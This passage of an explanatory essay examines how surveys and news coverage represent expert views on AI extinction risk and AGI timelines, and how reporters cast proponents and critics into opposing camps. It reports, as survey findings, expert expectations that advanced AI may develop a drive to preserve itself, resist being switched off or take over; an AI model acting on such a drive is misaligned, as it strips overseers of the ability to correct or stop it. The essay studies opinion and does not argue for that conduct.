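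Forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. When they asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. The format of the question mattered too. Researchers asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent put that point 17 years away. Those asked to give the chance for fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, put it 34 years away.

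A reporter could therefore write several accurate headlines from one survey, such as "AI researchers expect machines to outdo humans by 2047" and "AI researchers expect jobs to last until the next century."

### Why "only 3 percent worry" does not follow

A newer survey seems to show the opposite about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4 percent named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1).

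The University College London team calls this a corrective to the attention that extinction receives in the media and in policy. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in the headline of her article about the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the London survey let people name only one worry. Suppose a researcher, Mina, thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity and is almost certain that it will flood next year's elections with convincing lies. She would write "misinformation" if asked for her greatest worry, and "5" if Grace asked her for the probability of extinction. If every researcher were like Mina, nobody in the London survey would name existential risk, and the median in Grace's survey would still be 5 percent.

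People may rank a worry first for reasons other than the size of the harm. It may be more likely, more immediate, easier to picture, or connected with their own work. A parent may fear a house fire enough to install smoke alarms and still worry most about the mortgage. The 3.4 percent is a minimum for the share of respondents who worry about extinction, and it doesn't show how the other 96.6 percent regard it.

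The earlier survey, by Grace and colleagues, found both attitudes in the same sample of researchers. When asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. The sample's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 or 10 percent.

The rank of a worry also depends on how finely the coders divide the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into 51 categories, and existential risk came 16th. "Alignment and control", the fear that AI will not act on human values or stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0 percent of answers. If no answer fell into both, the two combined would make up 7.4 percent and rank fourth, just above jobs. Merging other categories would raise their ranks too. For example, nearly a quarter of the answers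 mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Karanam acknowledges that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about control.

O'Donovan and colleagues, in turn, fairly criticise the AI Impacts survey. They argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves them no way to describe the danger differently. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may write "5" because it looks like a modest number. But an open question that allows only one answer is also biased, towards whatever is on people's minds that week. The two surveys also measure different things.

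The London survey does support the team's broader claim that researchers' views vary. No single worry reached 11 percent. Researchers were also split on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is inevitable: 51 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and the rest chose neither. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5 percent against 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent against 10 percent). Researchers' beliefs about whether AGI is coming therefore partly predicted what they feared. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team as saying that this range of views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

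Tech Brew published that article in April 2025, eleven months before the paper appeared. The researchers had answered the questions between 20 June and 22 July 2024, so a newspaper that cites "a 2026 survey" is reporting opinions from the summer of 2024.

### Tools and agents

To find out why experts disagree so much, Field surveyed 111 of them on nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they give safety research a higher priority.

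These clusters are tendencies, and an expert can hold beliefs from both. Field linked two beliefs when the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They think the danger is exaggerated but still deserves researchers' attention, a view that neither Yampolskiy nor LeCun would express.

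| Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is large, but apparently only seven safety researchers took part, since all the averages Field reports for them are whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for instance). Most came from the fellowship programme in Cambridge where Field did the work. A reporter who wrote that "safety researchers overwhelmingly reject the off switch" would be generalising from that small group.

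Field also found that many experts don't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could also run the other way, since people who doubt the risks have little reason to learn the terms.

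### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to avoid some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Since June 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked for detailed forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" who were especially accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public. According to the institute's launch article, *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

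These experts disagree widely. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81 percent and the least optimistic quarter 30 percent or less. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, calculated that about half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A quotation such as "I expect X by 2040" leaves out both the disagreement and the speaker's uncertainty.

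The experts' professions explained very little of the difference between their forecasts. The institute compared the four groups on every question where a forecast could be faster or slower. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Reporters who call an economist for doubts and an industry engineer for enthusiasm are relying on a pattern that the institute didn't find. The groups are small, though, and only 20 of the industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the institute could have missed differences at the leading laboratories.

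The clearest gap was between the panel and the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In the same month Altman thought that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Musk put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100 percent. Demis Hassabis gave a more cautious estimate of five to ten years from August 2025. The panel's median forecasts implied slower progress than any of these. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2 percent by 2030, while Amodei had warned that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

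Amodei described something that "could" happen, while the panel gave a median forecast. An expert whose best guess is slight growth might also accept that mass unemployment could happen, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to when a story sets them side by side. The median also comes from people whom the institute chose for their standing. More than a third of them work in policy and a fifth are economists. That is a sensible mix for forecasting how AI will affect society, but the result is not the opinion of "AI researchers".

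The institute at first misreported one of the panel's results. It had described three possible states of AI in 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. It reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of this scenario, but it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for the world.

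These are different questions. Suppose Ida is certain that 23 percent of her colleagues will choose "rapid". Jo sees a 23 percent chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will choose it, and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both might reasonably answer 23, but only Jo thinks the panel might agree on rapid progress. Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute changed its text to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

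Readers also objected to the "slow" description, in which AI could already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A panellist who expected less had no lower option. An author of the report replied that "best match" was meant to include such people. That is reasonable, but it means a vote for "slow" may come from someone who expects quite a lot or someone who expects almost nothing.

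The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports new forecasts of AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May. It uses a demanding definition, under which a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' date is 2047.

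The median year of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and experts gave that an 80 percent chance. For the overall chance to reach 50 percent, the chance under that condition has to be 62.5 percent, because 0.8 times 0.625 is 0.5. That point is about halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, or around 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people's answers, but the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" is probably several years too early as a summary of the panel's view.

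### Who answers, and what that does to the average

Refusals can skew a survey just as they can skew a reporter's choice of sources. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Bostrom and Müller (2025) wrote to the 100 most cited people in AI in about 2013 and urged them to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

Researchers who did not reply could change the average considerably. The 15 percent who replied to Grace and colleagues gave extinction a mean probability of 16.2 percent on the question in the table's first row. If the other 85 percent would have given a mean of 2 percent, the mean for everybody would be about 4 percent. If they would have given 25 percent, it would be nearly 24 percent. The replies cannot rule out either case, although the extremes are unlikely.

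The London survey sampled a wider group but had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues randomly invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the 7,595 people who began the survey, but the 3,718 who answered the open question are 3.7 percent of those invited. About 77 percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are less informative about company staff. The team also expects that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

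*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which organisers at Harvard asked people attending an event on AI existential risk a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band and the mean was 50.5 percent, while AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent. Self-selection is a likely reason for the gap, since people who attend such an event mostly already think human extinction is possible. The paper names other possible reasons, including a small change in the question and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

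The same caution applies to people who work on the dangers of AI. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders in the field, were surveyed on their views, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and their mean was 34 percent. That is several times what AI researchers in general had said. People who think the risk is negligible probably would not have attended, and none of the 59 gave an estimate below 5 percent.

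Even so, the 59 disagreed widely, with estimates from 5 to 95 percent. The most common answers were in the twenties, and nine people said 70 percent or more. No one's estimate was as high as Yampolskiy's. A reporter who calls Yampolskiy or Yudkowsky for "the AI safety view" will therefore print a number well above the median of a group that was probably already more alarmed than most experts.

Some of the disagreement was about what the terms meant. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count it as disempowerment if humans as they exist today were gone but human preferences still shaped the future. These two attendees could give very different probabilities of disempowerment while expecting similar futures.

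They also differed about what to fear. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The group leaned very slightly towards putting less effort into the danger that AI itself will take over, which is the focus of most news stories. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 wanted more effort on AI takeover, and those who expected AGI later wanted less.

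Commenters on the published results thought the sample was narrower than its description as leaders of the field implied. One said the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook and had sent them memos arguing for the priorities the survey then found. The organisers answered that many attendees had probably replied to the survey before reading the memos. Others listed groups with their own thinking, such as the campaign for a pause and academic machine learning, whose sharpest critics might not have been present. The true spread among people who work on existential risk is therefore probably wider than 5 to 95 percent suggests, at least at the lower end.

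### When opinion moves faster than surveys

The attendees' median date for AGI was 2033, and about two months later the institute's panel said 2050. Much of the gap probably comes from who was selected, since the definitions don't explain it. The summit's AGI had to be able to do more than 90 percent of all jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, and several attendees said that robots would be the slowest part. The panel's definition left out physical work but required the machine to beat the best tenth of professionals in every remaining occupation. Each definition therefore has a condition that pushes its date later.

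Expert opinion has also moved quickly at times. In surveys by Grace's team, the expected date for machines that outdo people at every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether this was a real response to evidence or the old habit of predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years. The date of 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. This fits such a habit, but it may be a coincidence, since the two groups and definitions differ.

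Some of the panel's expectations were out of date almost at once. The panel had forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could finish with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Most of a year's predicted progress had arrived with more than seven months left.

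The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has publicly moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and, in one ending, destroys humanity. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". At the end of December the group delayed its forecast dates by about three years, and in January The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expected the key milestones around 2030.

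The forecasts shortened again in 2026. In the spring, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. On 10 November the group announced a sharp revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. By that they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

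A METR report on Anthropic did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland's group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the group's August model, even its most aggressive forecaster had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that level by November. The new forecast depends heavily on one estimate, for which METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

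Others changed their forecasts at the same time. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In a video essay published on 13 November, Patel said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away", Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. Patel also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

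Not everyone who follows the subject closely agreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz also thought many of the revisions came from people who should have changed their minds months earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

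| Who | When they answered | What they were forecasting | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of jobs, manual ones included | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
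| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers replace the best human ones | 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The dates in the last three rows come from individuals and a six-author team who publish because they have something to say, so they don't show whether experts in general have changed their views since the spring. The panel's answers, which were given that spring, can't show this either. A reporter writing in December 2026 has a careful survey that is seven months old and recent forecasts from a few unrepresentative people.

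Surveys can show that a forecaster is in a minority, but not whether the forecast will prove right. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a combined forecast that AI would solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. A mathematician who told a newspaper then that it would take three years would have looked like a crank. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. I. J. Good was also in a minority with his forecast for the twentieth century, and he was wrong.

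## How does coverage sort proponents and critics into camps?

Reporters more often put an expert on one side of a debate than report, as survey researchers can, that the expert's forecast falls near the middle of the range. Coverage of advanced AI often uses four pairs of opposing sides: utopia against catastrophe, "doomers" against "accelerationists", safety against ethics, and heroes against villains. Each pair describes a real disagreement but leaves out people whose views fit neither side.

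### Four pairs of camps

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, complains in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that stories about AI saving everyone or killing everyone crowd out the rest. The economist Robin Hanson has made a serious forecast of transformative AI that fits neither story. He expects a jump in growth, but also wages so low that people would have to live on what they own. He thinks a sudden AI takeover is unlikely, and argued the point at length with Yudkowsky online in 2008.

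"Doomer" is mostly an opponents' word for someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity. The Atlantic put it in the headline of Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). An accelerationist wants AI built as fast as possible, and some enthusiasts chose that name for themselves. These two labels reduce many questions to whether to speed up or slow down. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for both. He wanted faster work on technologies that protect people, such as defences against epidemics and cyberattacks, and great caution about superintelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus agrees with many "doomers" about policy and signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause, but he disagrees with their forecast and doubts that the current kind of AI leads to human-level intelligence.

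Anthis and colleagues found the same choice between slowing down and speeding up in their interviews and in a large collection of articles and social media posts. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on familiar frames. They also cite Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, who propose four narratives for AI news: existential risk, acceleration, immediate risks to society, and a balanced view of the risks.

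Critics of AI safety research argue that it competes with AI ethics for money and attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, found many bold and poorly supported claims, and want more attention to how companies own and deploy AI today. The competition may be real, but the two groups can still want some of the same rules. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru and three co-authors of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models published a reply to the pause letter. They dismissed its talk of powerful digital minds as hype but agreed with several of its recommendations, including one they had made two years earlier, for watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic media. The headline "Ethicists attack pause letter" would have been accurate but would have left out this agreement.

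Reporters also cast people as heroes and villains. Hinton becomes the scientist who left Google to warn the world, while a chief executive who signs a statement on extinction and keeps building AI becomes a hypocrite. This framing hides a view that people at some leading laboratories say they hold, which is that the technology is dangerous but somebody will build it anyway, so careful builders are better than careless ones. That argument may be self-serving, and it may be wrong because every extra competitor can speed up the race, but calling its supporters villains doesn't show whether it is either.

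Sorting people by allegiance can also lead to plain mistakes. Bareis and colleagues write that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen is among the best-known opponents of the people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, so this puts him in the wrong camp.

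### How much AI news is about extinction?

Weiss-Blatt writes that doomsday scenarios "flooded" the media in the months after ChatGPT's release. She points to Time's June 2023 cover, which read "The End of Humanity" with the letters A and I highlighted. She also cites a British analysis of headlines from early 2023, in which only 13 percent were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI.

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the 16,312 that reported some harm or risk, summarise each harm, and sort the summaries into categories. One article can fall into several categories.

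| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election lies | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive images, violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

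Existential risk came fifth of six, with about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of all 42,853 articles, including those that reported no harm. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI's harms, and left-leaning ones in 6.8 percent.

The rank of existential risk is less certain than it looks in the table. The team began with 12 categories and dropped six because the language model missed too many cases of each. Existential risk is fifth among the remaining six, and its place among all 12 is unknown. In a test on 1,060 summaries, the model also put about 15 percent into a plainly wrong category. The articles came mostly from free sites because the team failed to retrieve nearly three-quarters of the articles it wanted, often because of paywalls.

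A low average is also compatible with a short surge in coverage. The sample covers 34 months, and Weiss-Blatt is describing only a few of them. If a third of the 1,180 articles had appeared between April and June 2023, there would have been about 130 a month in that period and about 25 a month the rest of the time, and the overall share would still be 7 percent.

Some articles also reach far more people than others. According to Weiss-Blatt, a Guardian journalist said that his piece on the worst outcomes of AI had drawn five times as many readers as his piece on the best outcomes. If every article on existential risk drew five times as many readers as any other article on AI's harms, the 7 percent of articles on existential risk would get about 28 percent of the reading. The true multiple is probably smaller, since the journalist compared only two pieces. Even so, the evidence fits a press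 that wrote mainly about jobs, elections, privacy and bias, but whose stories about extinction were unusually conspicuous for a while.

The same team looked more closely at the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. The study sorted risks into seven categories and included extinction under the safety and failures of AI systems. Within that category, left-leaning outlets in the United States wrote about chatbots whose safeguards people could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that could annihilate humankind.

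Coverage of discrimination showed a similar split, with right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets disagreeing about who suffers it. It appeared in 36 percent of articles in right-leaning outlets and 25 percent in left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets described, for example, chatbots skewed against conservatives and an image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets described, for example, mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and police who arrested a pregnant woman after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a carjacker. Counting only how often each side mentioned discrimination would miss this disagreement.

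Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles more often had cautionary morals about risk, greed and bias, while articles from the other regions put more emphasis on progress and cooperation. The researchers estimate that 33 percent of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions.

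But 41 percent of the North American articles that only mentioned AI, or turned up in the search by accident, were also negative, so articles about AI were less negative than this comparison group. Once Piper and Pearman accounted for negative tone, the gap between regions in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. North American readers who find AI news grim may largely be noticing the general tone of North American newspapers. The two models often disagreed about which morals were most common, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the result for any single keyword.

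Hopeful and fearful stories may also share a premise. João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who wrote the study of three newspapers that the University of Manchester summarises, call the coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI in public, and journalists take part in the struggle as well as report on it. Comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three papers, as was the assumption that AI's impact is unavoidable, even if nobody knows what form it will take.

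Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. He thinks newspapers should have given more room to people who call for radical resistance. Weiss-Blatt, by contrast, thinks the press was too uncritical of people who want to stop AI. They can both be partly right, because a newspaper can print many warnings that AI might kill everyone but few arguments that a town should refuse a data centre.

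### When the weakest argument stands for the group

A story can quote every source accurately and still misrepresent a camp by choosing weak spokespeople. In the usual straw man fallacy, an arguer misstates an opponent's argument and refutes the misstatement. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), by the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, adds a version in which the arguer picks a weak opponent and treats refuting them as refuting the whole opposition. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) raises the possibility that lecturers do this in ordinary teaching. Reporters who call whoever is available could also do it without meaning to.

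This version is now often called the weak man. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, used the term in *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014). In his example, an atheist attacks religion by describing the Westboro Baptist Church, a tiny American congregation that pickets funerals. The description may be accurate, but people who hear it often enough start to picture the picketers when they hear the word "religion", instead of a local church. Alexander adds that people who have seen a bad argument for an idea refuted are more likely to doubt better arguments for it later.

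He also sees the other side. Anyone the congregation harasses has every right to complain, even though the complaint will unfairly damage other believers.

Picking out a weak argument can be harmless and, according to *Don't Feed the Trolls* (2014), may even help a discussion by clearing bad arguments out of the way. It becomes a fallacy when the arguer uses it to end the discussion early and to suggest that the other side isn't worth hearing.

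Weiss-Blatt's essay crosses that line. She mentions Yudkowsky's speculation that an AI with the goal of making diamonds might kill everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. She then writes that such scenarios are "riddled with holes" but that the validity of the claims "hardly matters", because the movement cares about keeping up a shared story. Yudkowsky used the diamond example to illustrate that almost any goal, pursued without limit, calls for more resources. A reader may find the example silly, but Weiss-Blatt also dismisses concerns that don't depend on it. Hinton and Bengio can fear losing control of AI without relying on the example, and most of the leaders surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

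Proponents do the same to critics. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that a language model, even a "GPT-5000", could not learn from text that pushing a table moves an object on it. Within about a year, chatbots were easily answering questions like this about physical objects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the remark in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, along with failed predictions by Marcus, to argue that sceptics keep underestimating deep learning.

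LeCun, one of the most eminent sceptics alive, was wrong in his prediction about pushing a table, and his error counts heavily against anyone who thinks that text cannot teach a machine about the physical world. But it has no bearing on the views of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts how quickly firms will change, or the forecaster Theodore Modis, who doubts that growth curves keep rising. A reporter who presents LeCun's remark as the sceptics' case makes it look as if Acemoglu and Modis have lost an argument they never made.

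*Don't Feed the Trolls* describes two related errors. One is to invent a foolish view and attribute it to "some" without finding anyone who holds it, as in "some fear killer robots will soon rise up". The other is to improve a bad argument so much that its critics look unfair. Suppose a chief executive boasts that AI will cure every disease in five years, and a biologist calls this nonsense. If the reporter rewrites the boast as a forecast of faster drug discovery, the biologist seems to be denying something reasonable.

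### Two cases, 2021 and 2025

Alexander himself became an example of what he had written about. In June 2020 he took Slate Star Codex offline because The New York Times intended to print his full name in an article, and more than 7,500 people signed a petition against it. The article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* by the technology reporter Cade Metz, appeared in February 2021. In The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, the blogger Tanner Greer pointed out that people were arguing about several questions at once. One was whether the newspaper should have named Alexander. Another was whether it misrepresented the blog and the rationalists who read it, and only that one concerns who speaks for whom.

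Metz presented the blog as a way to understand how the people building influential technology thought. He mentioned the rationalists' fear of AI and Yudkowsky's part in introducing the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, who invested in them. One of his sources, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist in Lausanne who studies social networks, worried that the blog was letting extremist views trickle into the technology industry. Metz also quoted Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had criticised Kurzweil's forecasts, and who compared the rationalists to hippies with an unusual interest in probability theory. Metz wrote much more about the people rationalists associated with than about why they thought AI was dangerous.

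Members and friends of the community accepted some of this. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) understood the central thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he thought the benefit was worth the risk.

In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander disputed particular passages, including Metz's claim that he had aligned himself with Charles Murray, the co-author of a book that linked race and IQ. Alexander had agreed with Murray about poverty, the subject of the post in question. In Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, the economist Noah Smith disputed Slate Star Codex's supposed influence. He argued that a decade of the blog had evidently not moved technology companies to the right, since they had supported the Black Lives Matter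 protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. That evidence is now dated, since Musk and Andreessen endorsed Trump in 2024, though their endorsements don't show that the blog influenced them.

Even people who disliked the article disagreed about its motives. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* accused the newspaper of misinforming its readers. In Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias called the article terrible but found Alexander's explanation of it too conspiratorial. The journalist Eric Newcomer defended the article. For his *Weekend reading*, he asked Alexander about a 2014 email concerning the neoreactionaries, a far-right movement whose followers had commented on the blog. Alexander declined to discuss it, and Topher Brennan, who had posted screenshots of the email, said they were entirely real.

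The email weakens the charge that Metz picked a weak man. Extremists who merely turned up in the comments would have been a poor guide to the blog, but Alexander's interest in their ideas made the subject a fair one for a reporter. His own essay also allows people to complain about an unpleasant minority. None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, but a reader who first encountered the rationalists in this article might well have dismissed that question along with the neoreactionaries.

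Reporters covering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 were writing about prominent figures. Yudkowsky is the rationalists' founding figure, Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the book gives their case in their own words. A month before it came out, Wong opened the Atlantic article with Soares, who was not saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason. They resemble Felix, the member of the invented club who cashed in his pension, but they run organisations. The detail about retirement is good evidence that they are sincere but has no bearing on whether they are right. Wong's article did take the argument seriously, and its subtitle described the alarmed voices as "harder to dismiss". In September The New York Times published Kevin Roose's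 profile of Yudkowsky, with "prophet of doom" in the headline.

This time the disagreement came from people who share the fear. Alexander reviewed the book and agreed that the danger was serious, but found its story of an AI takeover hard to believe because it relied on a sudden leap in the machine's abilities. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, also takes the danger of a takeover seriously, but he was disappointed that the book did not do more to answer earlier criticism or account for what researchers had learned from recent AI systems.

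Metz could have met much of the rationalists' complaint by quoting ordinary members on what they believed. A reporter covering the book had the right people and only needed to add a sentence on how many of those who worry about AI share the authors' near-certainty. Most of the leaders who answered the survey at the Summit on Existential Security, five months later, did not share it. The word "doom" also leaves out the condition in the book's title, and "prophet of doom" sounds like someone who thinks nothing can be done. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die *if* somebody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to prevent it.

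### Who pays for the warning?

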